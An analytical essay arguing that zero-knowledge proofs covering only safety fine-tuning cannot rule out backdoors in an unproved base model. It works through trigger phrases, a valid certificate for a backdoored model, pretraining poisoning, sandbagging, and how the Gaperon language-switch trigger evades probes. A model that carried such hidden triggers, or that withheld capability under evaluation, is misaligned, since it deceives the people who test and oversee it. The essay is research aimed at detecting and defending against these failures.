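# Hidden Behaviours in an Unproved Base Model That Survive Proved Safety Fine-Tuning

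## Training stages, backdoors and proofs of training

Developers train large language models in stages. Pretraining comes first, uses the largest share of the computing power, and turns a set of random numbers into a model that can continue almost any text. Safety fine-tuning comes later, is much shorter, and is meant to make the model refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave as its developer intends. Since 2023, cryptographers have been working on proofs of training, which let a developer convince an outsider that a declared training procedure really ran without revealing the model or the data. These proofs take a lot of computation, and the ones that work for language models cover only fine-tuning. A developer could therefore prove that it ran its safety stage correctly while leaving the earlier stages unproved. If the pretrained model already had an unwanted behaviour and the safety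 stage failed to remove it, the released model would still have that behaviour even though the proof was valid.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and adapters

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers by which it multiplies its input to compute an output. Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent. In each training step, the developer runs the model on a new batch of examples and computes a loss, a number that is high when the output is bad. The developer then works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss and moves every weight a little in that direction.

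In pretraining, the examples are ordinary text, and the loss measures how badly the model predicted each next token (a word or a piece of one). Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, write this loss as −Σ log p_θ(x_{i+1} | x_1 … x_i), where p_θ is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to the token that actually came next. For supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects requests with good responses, such as a dangerous question followed by a polite refusal. The loss formula is the same, except that a mask restricts the sum to the response tokens.

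Preference optimisation uses a different loss. Each example contains a better and a worse response to the same request, and the loss falls as the model shifts probability from the worse to the better. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a scoring rule or a second model scores them, and the updates make high-scoring responses more likely. All of these methods start from the pretrained weights, known as the base model.

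A developer can fine-tune a model by updating every weight or by training a small add-on, usually with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA keeps each original weight matrix W frozen, so the base model's weights are all unchanged after training. It trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the model computes with W + BA. The number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A, is the adapter's rank, and ranks of 8 or 16 are common. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, W has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A at rank 8 have 65,536 in total, or 0.4 per cent as many.

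### Backdoors and triggers

A hidden behaviour is a disposition of the model that the developer's declared tests do not bring out. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

Suppose a model answers every English question in English, unless the question contains the phrase "seven green lanterns", in which case it answers in French. The phrase is the trigger, and the switch to French is the planted behaviour. A tester could ask this model a million ordinary questions, get only English answers, and have no reason to try the phrase. A trigger can also be a topic or some other feature of the input. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the behaviour appears. If 97 of 100 questions with the phrase get French answers, the rate is 97 per cent. Measuring the rate again after further training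 shows how much of the backdoor survived.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

In a proof of training, the prover is the developer, who knows the weights, the training data and every intermediate value computed during the run. The verifier, who might be a regulator or a customer, knows only what the developer has declared and wants to check it, but the developer does not want to hand over the weights or the data.

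The developer begins by publishing commitments, which are short values that fix the weights and the data. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) requires a commitment to be binding, so that nobody can later open it to different contents, and hiding, so that it reveals nothing about them. One common construction is the Merkle tree, in which the developer hashes each training example, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single root is left. The developer can later show that an example was in the committed dataset by producing only the hashes along one path up to the root.

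The developer then makes a statement about the committed contents and attaches a zero-knowledge proof of it. The verifier, who already knows the commitments and the declared procedure, learns only that the statement is true. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how this works for neural networks. The prover rewrites the whole computation as algebraic equations over a finite field, such as the integers modulo a large prime, and shows that it knows values for all the intermediate variables that satisfy every equation.

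Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol reduces a claim about a sum of 2^n terms to n short rounds. In each round, the prover sends a low-degree polynomial and the verifier picks a random point at which to test it. A false polynomial agrees with the true one at only a few points, and the field that Liao and colleagues use has about 2^254 elements, so a cheating prover has practically no chance of passing. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the prover instead shows that each input-output pair it used appears in a public table of correct pairs.

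Three properties define such a proof system.

- **Completeness:** a prover who did the computation correctly can convince the verifier, except with negligible probability.
- **Soundness:** no prover with feasible computing power can get the verifier to accept a false statement, except with negligible probability.
- **Zero knowledge:** the verifier learns nothing from the proof beyond the truth of the statement.

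Soundness protects the statement exactly as the two parties wrote it down. It gives no protection on any matter that the statement leaves out.

### What a proof of training binds and what it hides

One training run can be written as

θ_T = F(θ_0; D, r)

where θ_0 is the set of starting weights, D is the data, r is the randomness, and θ_T is the set of weights after T steps. F is the declared procedure, including the loss, the rule for updating weights and the size of each update. The randomness r decides, among other things, which examples go into which batch and what values a LoRA adapter has at the start. In pretraining, θ_0 is random numbers. In safety fine-tuning, θ_0 is the base model, so the output of one F is the input of the next. A proof that covers the safety stage alone, a stage proof, takes that input as given.

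A proof can bind the developer to all of these while hiding most of them from the verifier. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025), the verifier receives a hash of θ_0, a description of F, a commitment to D and a policy for choosing random seeds. The batches, the intermediate values and the internal state of the update rule stay private. θ_0 is a public model, so anyone who has a copy can check the hash. Liao and colleagues also hide the base weights, the adapter and the training examples. Their verifier's only information about the base model is a fingerprint. This prevents the developer from swapping in another base model later, but it would look equally random whether or not the model had a backdoor.

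The proof must restrict how the randomness r is chosen. If the statement required only that *some* r led from θ_0 to θ_T, a developer could run the training many times and prove whichever run it preferred. Akgül and colleagues therefore fix the seed policy in advance. In one mode, the verifier can recompute from a public seed which examples each batch contained. In a second mode, the choice of examples stays hidden, and the developer proves only that each example came from the committed dataset and that the batches kept to declared quotas. The second mode is a weaker check on r.

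The F in the proof also differs from ordinary training. Graphics processors use floating-point arithmetic, with rounding that depends on the order of operations, while these proof systems work with exact integers. The developer has to train in a fixed-point approximation, or show that the real run stayed within some tolerance of it. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang consider this gap acceptable for proving a single answer from a model, but not for proving what the hardware did during training. Akgül and colleagues report that their approximation raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2 to 3 per cent, so the loss of quality seems small for fine-tuning.

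### Why developers would prove only fine-tuning

The obstacle to proving training is the amount of computation the prover must do. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that training is harder to prove than a single answer because a training run is long and often randomised, and each step depends on the state left by the previous one. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value, including all the gradients, using arithmetic that AI chips were not built for.

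The first experiments with proofs of training used small models. In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023), Garg, Goel and colleagues worked with logistic regression, a simple model that predates neural networks. The data-dependent phase of proving still took almost an hour. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues presented Kaizen, which proves training steps of an image network with 10 million weights. Proving one step on a batch of 16 images took 15 minutes. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that the network was a smaller, simplified version of VGG-11.

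*zkDL* (2023) claims a proving time of less than a second per step, compared with Kaizen's fifteen minutes, for an eight-layer network that also has 10 million weights, on batches of 64. The two figures are hard to compare because the networks differ, *zkDL* relies on a GPU implementation, and Kaizen does extra work. Kaizen folds the proof of each new step into the proof of all earlier ones, which adds to the proving time but leaves the verifier with a single 1.63-megabyte proof that can be checked in 130 milliseconds, however long the run was.

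LoRA made proofs of training feasible for language models. The base weights never change during a LoRA run, so the prover can commit to them once and reuse the commitment at every step. Liao and colleagues proved single LoRA steps on models of 3 to 13 billion weights in 122 to 249 seconds, with one training example per step. Computing commitments took longer, at 156 to 554 seconds, which they report separately. Xia and colleagues put the proving time at about a thousand times that of the same step without a proof. When they ran the system themselves (they list it as VeriLoRA, and Taotao Wang is an author of both papers), a step on a 13-billion-weight model with an input of 2,048 tokens took 327 seconds and needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte card has. Checking the proof took 14 to 31 per cent as long as making it, much longer than the under four seconds reported in the original paper.

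Akgül and colleagues claim much faster times of 16.8 seconds per step for rank-8 adapters and 31.2 seconds for rank-16 adapters. But they do not name the base model, and Xia and colleagues list its size as "not reported" in their comparison. The slower figures are safer to rely on until someone repeats the measurement on a known model.

Even these proofs are affordable for a short training stage. For a 13-billion-weight model, each step with one example takes 249 seconds of proving and 554 seconds of commitments, so 10,000 steps would take about 93 days on one graphics card. With 64 examples per step, and assuming the time grows in proportion, the total is about 6,000 card-days, which 600 cards could complete in ten days if they proved different steps in parallel. A large developer could pay for this if a regulator or a customer cared enough.

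Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe a frontier pretraining run as millions of steps on models with hundreds of billions of weights, spread over clusters of a kind that no existing proof system handles. They cite an earlier estimate that proving such a run would multiply its cost by about 500,000, which would turn 100 million dollars into 50 trillion. The estimate is rough, but even the thousandfold overhead of a LoRA step would raise the cost to 100 billion dollars. Liang and colleagues also call it impractical to prove every backward pass of a large language model, and they prove a score of the finished model instead. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues believe a different design could bring the cost on the training side down to a few per cent, with a proof of concept in about 36 months, but their figures for the whole system are still estimates.

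The fine-tuning proofs that are practical to compute also cover only LoRA. Akgül and colleagues say that proving updates to all the weights still takes a lot of computation. They sketch how preference losses would fit into their protocol, but report only supervised runs. A developer whose safety training consists of long reinforcement learning on the full model has no ready-made proof system for it.

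Cost aside, many developers could not prove pretraining. A company that fine-tunes another laboratory's open-weight model downloads the weights θ_0 but has neither the pretraining data nor a record of the run.

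## Why a proof of safety fine-tuning does not establish a safe model

A regulator who checks a stage proof and concludes that the released model is safe is relying on an argument with two premises.

1. The developer ran the declared safety procedure F correctly on the base model θ_0, so θ_T = F(θ_0; D, r).
2. F turns any base model it might be given into a model with the safety property Q.

If both premises are true, θ_T has Q. But the stage proof supports only premise 1. Premise 2 is a claim about how learning works, and checking the arithmetic of one run gives the regulator no evidence about it.

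Whether a model with a backdoor can satisfy Q depends on what Q is. Suppose Q means that the model refuses harmful requests however the user words them. A backdoor that switches off refusals when a certain phrase appears would violate this Q, because some wordings contain the phrase. A model with a backdoor can still satisfy a weaker property, such as refusing 99 per cent of the requests in a test set. People who call a model safe usually mean something closer to the stronger property, so it is the more relevant Q here.

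### The missing precondition

Program verification has a standard notation for this, which comes from a logic that the computer scientist Tony Hoare proposed in 1969. In its modern form, {P} F {Q} means that if the precondition P holds before program F runs, and F finishes, then the condition Q holds afterwards.

For a program that adds 1 to a whole number x, the triple {x ≥ 10} x := x + 1 {x > 10} is correct. Without the precondition it fails, since a run that starts from 3 ends at 4. Now suppose a developer commits to a hidden number, runs the program, and proves in zero knowledge that the committed output is exactly one more than the committed input. The proof could be flawless even if the output is 4. To conclude that the output is above 10, the verifier needs separate evidence that the hidden input was at least 10.

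Premise 2 has the form {true} F {Q}, where "true" is the condition that every starting state meets. This is a very strong claim about safety fine-tuning, and theorists have proved it false for some specially constructed base models. A more defensible argument replaces it with two weaker premises: that {P} F {Q} holds for some narrower condition P, and that θ_0 satisfies P. The proof of the fine-tuning stage then supplies only one of the argument's three premises.

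It is hard to say what P should be. Good base models must satisfy it, it must be strong enough to guarantee that F ends in Q, and someone must be able to check it before running F. The weakest precondition, which covers every starting state from which F ends in Q, makes {P} F {Q} true by definition, but nobody could check whether θ_0 satisfies it without already knowing whether θ_T has Q. P can't be Q itself either, because a base model fresh from pretraining will continue harmful text as readily as any other text, which is why the developer runs F.

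P could instead describe where the weights came from, for example that they resulted from honest pretraining on untampered data. Hoare's rule for running two programs in sequence then applies, with pretraining as the first program, G. If {R} G {P} and {P} F {Q} both hold, then running G and then F takes any state satisfying R to a state satisfying Q. G must therefore establish P, and P must be sufficient for F. A proof that covers only F leaves the verifier to take P on trust.

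### What Verifiable Fine-Tuning proves

The two main proof systems for language-model fine-tuning have precise theorem statements, so readers can check what each assumes about the base model.

The claim that Akgül and colleagues prove in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* is that there are batches from the committed dataset, and internal values of the optimiser (the rule for updating weights), for which every update follows the declared program and the sequence of updates leads from weights with hash h_0 to weights with hash h_T. By their soundness statement, if the verifier accepts the proof, such batches and values exist, within agreed rounding tolerances, except with negligible probability. The base model appears in the claim only as the starting weights, and the claim would have the same form for any others.

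Because the base model is public, outsiders can study it, but a public model can have a backdoor too.

Their threat model lists six things that a dishonest trainer might try:

- using examples that the declared policy excludes
- changing the training settings
- skipping or repeating steps
- altering the optimiser's internal state
- exceeding the rounding tolerances
- tampering with the records of where the data came from

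The list does not include starting from a bad base model. The outside attackers considered want to learn about the private training data. The tests, too, focus on the training run. Raising the learning rate partway through a run and altering an optimiser setting both made the proofs fail, as they should. In a simulation with many separate clients, random audits also caught excluded examples.

Akgül and colleagues measured safety behaviour, but outside the proof. They added 15,000 examples of refusals and policy compliance to the training data and compared a proved run with an ordinary run of the same procedure. The two had the same precision and recall on refusals, within statistical noise. This is good evidence that the approximations needed for the proof don't harm safety training. The comparison can't show that the training worked on a base model with a backdoor, because neither run started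 from one. Akgül and colleagues mention that others could later attach safety constraints, such as "toxicity counters", to the proof.

The proof also gives little assurance that the run contained much safety training. Its quotas only set upper limits. The limit for safety data is 1,800 items per pass through the data, so a run with no refusal examples would satisfy it. If the developer uses the mode that hides which examples went into each batch, the verifier can't count the refusals unless the developer reveals the totals. Even then, the totals depend on tags in the data, and the verifier can't read the hidden examples to check whether the tags are accurate.

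Akgül and colleagues write that verification of training is "hollow without credible claims about the data". The same reasoning should apply to the starting weights, which were trained on far more data than any fine-tuning set contains.

### What VeriLoRA proves

In *VeriLoRA*, the 2026 conference version of *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues describe a protocol that takes as input a model with frozen pretrained weights, randomly initialised adapter matrices, a learning rate and a training set. It outputs a trained adapter with proofs that the developer computed every forward pass, backward pass and update correctly. The protocol places no condition on the pretrained weights.

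The soundness theorem limits the probability that a verifier accepts "incorrectly computed operations" from a cheating prover. The limit is a sum of small error terms, one for each step of the proof. For a sumcheck with m rounds and polynomials of degree at most d, the term is md/|F|, where |F| is the size of the finite field. With 40 rounds, degree 3 and a field of 2^254 elements, this is about 4 × 10^-75. A trillion such steps would add up to only about 4 × 10^-63. Other terms cover the lookup tables and the chance that someone breaks the commitment scheme. A backdoor in the base model doesn't increase any of these terms, because the developer can compute every operation on the backdoored weights correctly.

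The fingerprint of the base model looks equally random with or without a backdoor, and the zero-knowledge theorem extends this to the whole proof. Liao and colleagues define zero knowledge using a simulator, an algorithm that, without access to the prover's secrets, produces transcripts that no efficient test can tell from real ones. Transcripts from clean and backdoored base models both look like the simulator's output, so no efficient test can tell them apart.

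Neither theorem is about the model's behaviour. The experiments don't test safety either, since Liao and colleagues trained on C4, a general collection of web text, and reported the resources needed to make and check the proofs.

Related schemes also focus on false records. *ZKPROV* (2025) includes a proof that the committed weight differences lead from the base model to the fine-tuned one, so that a provider can't pass off arbitrary differences as fine-tuning. *Training Witnesses* (2026) considers an attacker who controls the training script, the data pipeline, and the machine's memory and storage, and who wants to get forged information into a valid proof. A developer whose base model already has a backdoor can produce a valid proof of fine-tuning without forging anything.

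### A valid certificate for a backdoored model

Suppose a company downloads an open model from a public repository. The uploader had planted a backdoor that makes the model answer any harmful request containing the phrase "seven green lanterns". Unaware of this, the company trains a LoRA adapter on thousands of refusals, none of which contains the phrase, and the backdoor survives. The fine-tuned model refuses 99 out of 100 ordinary harmful requests, but it answers 97 out of 100 that include the phrase.

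The company then publishes a certificate in the style of Akgül and colleagues. Every statement in it is true.

| Statement in the certificate | Why it is true here |
|---|---|
| The starting weights have hash h_0. | A file with a backdoor has a hash like any other file. |
| h_0 is the hash of the public model. | The company used exactly the file in the repository. |
| The company committed to its dataset before training, and every example came from it. | The company used only its own refusal data. |
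| The batches followed the declared sampling rule and quotas. | The company followed both. |
| The losses and gradients are correct within the tolerances. | The formulas are the same for any weights. |
| The optimiser settings matched the declared ones at every step. | The company never changed them. |
| The base weights stayed frozen. | Only the adapter changed, so all the backdoored weights are still in the released model. |
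| The company didn't skip, repeat or reorder any steps. | The hashes link each step to the next without a gap. |
| The released weights have hash h_T. | Customers get the model that the company trained. |

If the company had started from a clean copy of the same model, the certificate would contain the same nine statements with different hashes. Assuming the company would have been equally willing to publish that version, the certificate is no evidence either way about this backdoor. A regulator who put the chance of a surviving backdoor from the base model at 2 per cent before seeing the certificate should not change that estimate after seeing it.

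The proof should still make the regulator less worried about some kinds of tampering. It would have failed if the company had slipped undeclared examples into the run or edited the weights by hand before release. If the regulator had put another 3 per cent on such tampering, the proof would bring that figure close to zero. This benefit may well justify the cost of the proof, but it comes entirely from premise 1.

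### "The proofs never claimed safety"

A cryptographer might object that none of this is a flaw in the proofs, because the theorems are about correct computation and anyone who reads them as a guarantee of safe behaviour has misread them.

This describes the theorems correctly, but the claims surrounding them are less careful. Akgül and colleagues describe their system in their abstract as "closing a critical trust gap for regulated and decentralized deployments". Liao and colleagues write of "secure and trustworthy deployment" in "sensitive or untrusted environments", and their earlier preprint claimed "provable security and correctness". In that phrase, "security" refers to properties of the proof system, but a buyer could easily take it to mean the security of the model. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* goes further and lists data poisoning and planted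 backdoors among the attacks a client faces when nobody verifies the training.

That last point is fair if the client outsources the work. A client who picks the base model, the data and the procedure, and hires someone else to run it, mainly has to worry that the trainer will do something different, which a proof of correct execution addresses. With a safety certificate, the developer being checked usually picks the base model as well, so the same theorem gives the verifier much less assurance.

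*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a review of security risks in AI-written software, recommends signing model weights and training data so that platforms can verify exactly which version of a model they run. It separately calls for backdoor removal methods that come with verifiable evidence that the backdoor is gone. A stage proof is like a very detailed signature. It establishes how the developer got from one set of weights to another, but not that any backdoor has been removed.

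The objection therefore settles who made the mistake. It doesn't give the regulator any reason to believe premise 2.

### "The procedure works on ordinary base models"

Another reply is that premise 2 requires too much. Developers need F to work only on the kind of base model people actually use, not on every conceivable set of weights, and they have plenty of experience with that kind of model.

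Suppose a developer has run F on 20 base models and got a safe model each time. If the next base model is drawn at random from the same source, this record supports a success rate of at least 86 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A longer record of successes would support a higher rate. This assumes that all 20 results really were safe, which is hard to establish for the reasons below. But if somebody chooses the base model because F fails on it, the success rate on ordinary models is irrelevant. An attacker needs only one exception and can put a lot of work into finding or building it.

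This reply is strongest when the developer pretrained the model itself and nobody interfered, because experience with similar models is then decent evidence. But "nobody interfered" is a claim about the history of θ_0, which is the same precondition again, and the stage proof doesn't cover it. The developer's honesty doesn't guarantee it either. An outsider who gets text into the pretraining data can influence the base model without the developer's knowledge, and a company that downloads a base model depends on everyone who handled it before.

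A guarantee that holds even for a deliberately chosen model takes a different form. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) studies how to clean a model that came from an untrusted party and may have a backdoor. It defines success by comparison with an ideal source of models, such as those the user would have got by training honestly themselves. The distribution of cleaned models must be very close to the distribution from that source. If the user would trust a model from the ideal source, and the measure of closeness captures what the user cares about, then the user should trust the cleaned model too. This argument doesn't require the incoming model to be typical. Neither Akgül and colleagues nor Liao and colleagues prove anything of this kind about fine-tuning.

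### "The base model passed its evaluations"

The developer could also try to establish the precondition by testing the base model before fine-tuning. A normal base model fails refusal tests, so it isn't obvious what a pass would mean. The developer would have to look for something more specific, such as strange behaviour on certain inputs. Testing the finished model avoids this difficulty, because Q is a property of the finished model. Tests of either model cover only the inputs that somebody tried.

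If a model passes a million tests drawn at random from some source of requests, its failure rate on that source is probably below 3 in a million. That is an excellent result for ordinary users, but it doesn't protect against somebody who knows the trigger, because that person doesn't draw requests at random.

Random testing is unlikely to find a trigger, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that each request has 50 words, and that each word is equally likely to be any of 10,000 common ones. The probability that a given run of three words matches a particular three-word trigger phrase is then 10^-12. A million requests contain 48 million such runs, so the chance that the phrase appears at least once is about 1 in 20,000. In real requests, some phrases are far more common than others, but anyone who plants a backdoor can pick a rare one.

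Liang and colleagues propose that the auditor keep the tests secret until the developer has committed to the weights. This stops the developer from tailoring the model to the tests, but the auditor still has to think of the trigger to find a hidden behaviour.

Access to the weights may not help either. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows that whoever trains a network that meets certain technical constraints can keep a secret input that exposes its backdoor in two queries. Nobody else can find such an input in a feasible amount of time, even with a complete description of the network.

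## What counts as a hidden behaviour and how it gets into a base model

Whether a behaviour is hidden depends on the developer's declared tests as well as on the weights. A test consists of an input and a rule for scoring the output. The tests can miss a behaviour because none of the inputs triggers it, or because the scoring rules treat the resulting outputs as normal. Once a tester adds a test that triggers the behaviour and flags the output, the behaviour is no longer hidden, even though the weights are the same.

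The timing of the developer's tests also matters. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes backdoors planted through the pretraining data. The attack success rate stayed low in the base models, which had not yet learned the chat format. The backdoors emerged when supervised fine-tuning taught the models that format. In a 4-billion-weight model, the rate after fine-tuning was 92 per cent for one trigger and 13 per cent for another, where a success meant that at least one of 32 attempts showed the behaviour. A developer who tested only the base model could have found almost nothing wrong, and then made the backdoor usable by fine-tuning.

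### Four kinds of hidden behaviour

A backdoor with a secret trigger is the hardest kind of hidden behaviour to find by chance. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a harmless example. If the prompt contains a short code, the model answers the question as usual but adds a fact about whales after its first sentence. Without the code, it never mentions whales. A tester who happened to use the code might still mark the answer as correct, because the rest of it answers the question correctly.

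An ordinary topic or setting can also trigger a hidden behaviour. For example, a model might write less secure code whenever the user mentions a certain country. This counts as a backdoor too, but ordinary testing is much more likely to set it off. If one request in 10,000 mentions the country, a million random requests will include about 100 that do. The tester still has to notice that those 100 answers are worse than the others, which probably means sorting the results by country.

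A slight bias can stay hidden without a trigger. Suppose a model should be indifferent between two suppliers but recommends one of them 52 per cent of the time. Each answer looks reasonable by itself. A tester would first need a reason to ask about those two suppliers, and would then have to ask roughly 4,900 questions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

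Reading the training data may not expose a bias either. *Subliminal learning across models* reports, in a comment under the post, a test in which the AI model Claude was given three datasets that each planted a bias. Claude was told that the data might be poisoned and asked what the poison was. It got one of the three right. The sample is tiny, but *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* also suggests that obvious signs of a bias can mislead. Some of its datasets contained very overt pro-Catholic content, yet they were less effective at planting a preference for Catholicism than data made by another method. Counting how often a subject is mentioned is therefore a poor way to predict what a model will learn about it.

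The last kind is withholding a capability, often called sandbagging. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 chemistry questions correctly when they look like an exam, but 85 when they look like a student's notes. A developer who used only the exam format would conclude that the model was weak at chemistry. The low score alone can't show whether the model is unable to answer correctly or just doesn't do so in that format. The difference matters most when the safety case for a model is that it can't do something dangerous.

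### Memorised text, censorship and documented behaviour

Large models can recite some passages from their training data when a user supplies the opening words. If the tests don't include those words, the recitation is a hidden behaviour under the definition, even though nobody chose the trigger. This makes hidden behaviours very common, and most are harmless. Reciting a nursery rhyme is compatible with any sensible version of the safety property Q, while reciting somebody's medical record probably isn't. It seems best to keep the definition broad and use Q to decide which hidden behaviours matter.

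Memorised text can also make the tests less informative. A model that has learned the answers to a test may pass it and still behave differently on new questions. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) found 24 per cent of the questions from MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, in the training data of the open model OLMo-2, compared with 1 per cent in the previous version's. The 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 scored 6.2 points higher on those questions than on the rest. But several other developers' models had similar gaps, and Godey and colleagues point out that the questions may be easier.

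Political censorship is hidden from a developer who tests a model only on mathematics and coding, but anyone who asks about the censored topics can see it. In February 2025, the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of the Chinese company DeepSeek's open-weight model R1 that it had trained further to remove such censorship. The censorship was already well known, so Perplexity could choose training examples and tests that targeted it, which a company can't do for a behaviour it doesn't know about.

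A behaviour can stay hidden from tests even after its makers have announced it. Researchers at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, planted harmless backdoors in their Gaperon models so that others could study them. The model card, Inria's *Gaperon-1125-8B*, discloses "three types of harmless data poisoning" but doesn't give the triggers. The paper's introduction also mentions three kinds, but its detailed account describes two: triggers that switch the output language, and 130 invented facts. The total of three may count the French and German triggers separately. A developer who reads the card learns that standard benchmarks are not enough for this model, but has to look elsewhere for what to test.

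### Who could be responsible

An outsider can try to poison pretraining data by publishing text on the web, but the developer's filters and sampling determine whether that text reaches the model and how often. Such poisoning can fail. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) reports early tests on Apertus, a model family whose makers put 50 trigger conversations, each repeated twice, into the pretraining data. The released models did not respond reliably to the trigger, although other experiments have succeeded with surprisingly few documents. A stage proof doesn't constrain an outsider who poisons pretraining data, because the poisoning happens before the proved run. It also wouldn't remove poisoned examples that were already in the fine-tuning data when the developer committed to it.

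A supplier of open weights has much more control. It chooses the pretraining data and procedure, and it can edit the weights directly before publishing them. The stage proof places no limits on what the supplier put in the file. If someone later discovers a backdoor in the public model, customers can still use the hash of the starting weights to tell which certified products started from that file.

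A developer that pretrains its own model controls every stage, and an insider controls whatever their job gives them access to. A stage proof constrains both during safety fine-tuning but not during pretraining. Either could also put bad examples into the fine-tuning data before the commitment or, in principle, tamper with the randomness used in training.

An insider could also plant a hidden behaviour during reinforcement learning. Li and Fung (2025), in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, describe an attack called BadGPT that compromises the reward model, which scores responses during training. A stage proof could bind the developer to a particular reward model without showing that it had not been compromised.

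Training can also produce hidden behaviours that nobody planted. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports cases from inoculation prompting, a fine-tuning method that adds requests for an unwanted trait to the training prompts so that the model learns to show the trait only on request. In some experiments, the trait also appeared under other prompts that nobody had intended as triggers. A stage proof would not prevent this, since there is no one to constrain and a correctly proved run could itself create the behaviour.

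### Gaperon-8B

Gaperon-8B is a useful test case because its makers have published what they planted. They both planted the backdoor and supply the weights to anyone who fine-tunes the model. They trained the model, which has 8 billion weights, on about 4 trillion tokens of English, French and code. The data included 25,600 English texts that continued in French after the phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", and another 25,600 texts that continued in German after a different Latin phrase. The model saw each text once.

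Godey and colleagues then tested the triggers on 1,000 English documents from outside the training data. The model switched to French in 98.9 per cent of cases and to German in 98.3 per cent.

The three Latin words of the trigger don't have to be in the right order. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, found that five of the six possible orders worked at least 96 per cent of the time, and the full reversal worked 70 per cent of the time. In the earlier calculation for a three-word trigger, accepting any order at these rates would raise the chance of finding it in a million random requests from about 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 3,500. The true chance is probably much lower, because these words hardly ever appear in ordinary requests.

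### How the trigger signal travels through the layers

Gaperon-8B has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. For each token, the model keeps a list of 4,096 numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to the values in this list. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the numbers for each token separately. The model predicts the next token from the last token's numbers.

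Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger by activation patching. They ran the model once with the trigger and once with noise in place of the trigger. They then repeated the noisy run, but copied in the numbers that one component had produced in the triggered run. If this brought back the preference for French, the component had carried part of the signal. They measured the preference as a logit difference (LD), the model's average score for a set of French tokens minus its average score for a set of English ones, and calculated

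recovery = 100 × (LD_patched − LD_noisy) / (LD_triggered − LD_noisy).

If the triggered run scores 5.5, the noisy run −0.9 and the patched run 3.1, recovery is 62.5 per cent.

The experiments suggest three phases. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather the trigger's nine tokens into the last position, with no single head responsible for more than about 3 per cent of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers without any MLP adding to it. In the last layer, the MLP turns it into a preference for French tokens, with a recovery of about 62 per cent.

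The middle phase matters most for testing. Kulumba and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the model's internal numbers whether text is French or English. The probes classified ordinary French correctly at every layer, but they classified triggered text as English at most of the middle and later layers. An auditor who searched those layers for signs of French would have missed the trigger.

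Kulumba and colleagues propose that the signal travels at right angles to the model's usual direction for French. The evidence for this is weaker, because they could not find a stable French direction in layers 16 to 29, where the signal was best hidden. They also describe the last position as a bottleneck, because replacing the activations there at any layer removed nearly all of the effect. This is unsurprising in the late layers, since the model computes every next token from that position. The replacement also worked at layer 5, which is more informative because it means later layers did not rebuild the signal from the other eight tokens.

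The trigger also seems to use parts of the model that handle language in general. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) ranked attention heads by their effect on triggered switching and by their effect on ordinary language choice. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the top ten heads in the two rankings had five in common for French and six for German. With 1,024 heads in total, chance would produce about 0.1 shared heads. Disabling the shared heads made the model worse at predicting German but had no significant effect on French, so although the overlap is well established, the heads' causal role in the French trigger is less clear.

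Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to try to separate the parts of the model that recognise the trigger from those that cause the switch. Sparse autoencoders are small networks trained to express a model's internal numbers as combinations of a few features. At layer 15, some features in the attention output detected the French trigger almost perfectly, but disabling them didn't stop the switch. Removing a selected set of features in the residual stream, however, cut the rate of French output from 82 to 3 per cent, and activating one of them produced French in 89 per cent of prompts without a trigger. Finding a component that responds to a trigger therefore doesn't establish which components to remove.

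### Does the instruction-tuned version keep the trigger?

Inria also released an instruction-tuned version of Gaperon-8B. Its model card, *Gaperon-1125-8B-SFT*, states that the model "inherits" the planted poisoning from its base model. The card reports results on eleven benchmarks but no trigger success rate, so "inherits" is better read as describing where the weights came from than as a measured result.

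The fine-tuning was substantial, with about 471,000 examples (7,364 steps of 64 each). If none of them contained the trigger, the model was not directly trained to ignore it. The 98.9 per cent rate could still have fallen, because the trigger came last in the input in Kulumba and colleagues' experiments, whereas in a chat it is followed by the formatting tokens that end the user's message. The trigger would have to affect the answer despite those tokens. Running the original 1,000 documents through both versions, with and without the chat format, would show how much of the effect remains.

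## How a behaviour can stay in the weights while training runs over it

Gradient descent changes a weight only if a small change in it would alter the loss on the current batch. If none of Gaperon's fine-tuning examples contained a Latin trigger, the weights behind the language switch changed only to the extent that they also affected answers to ordinary requests. A backdoor can therefore survive safety fine-tuning even if nobody designed it to.

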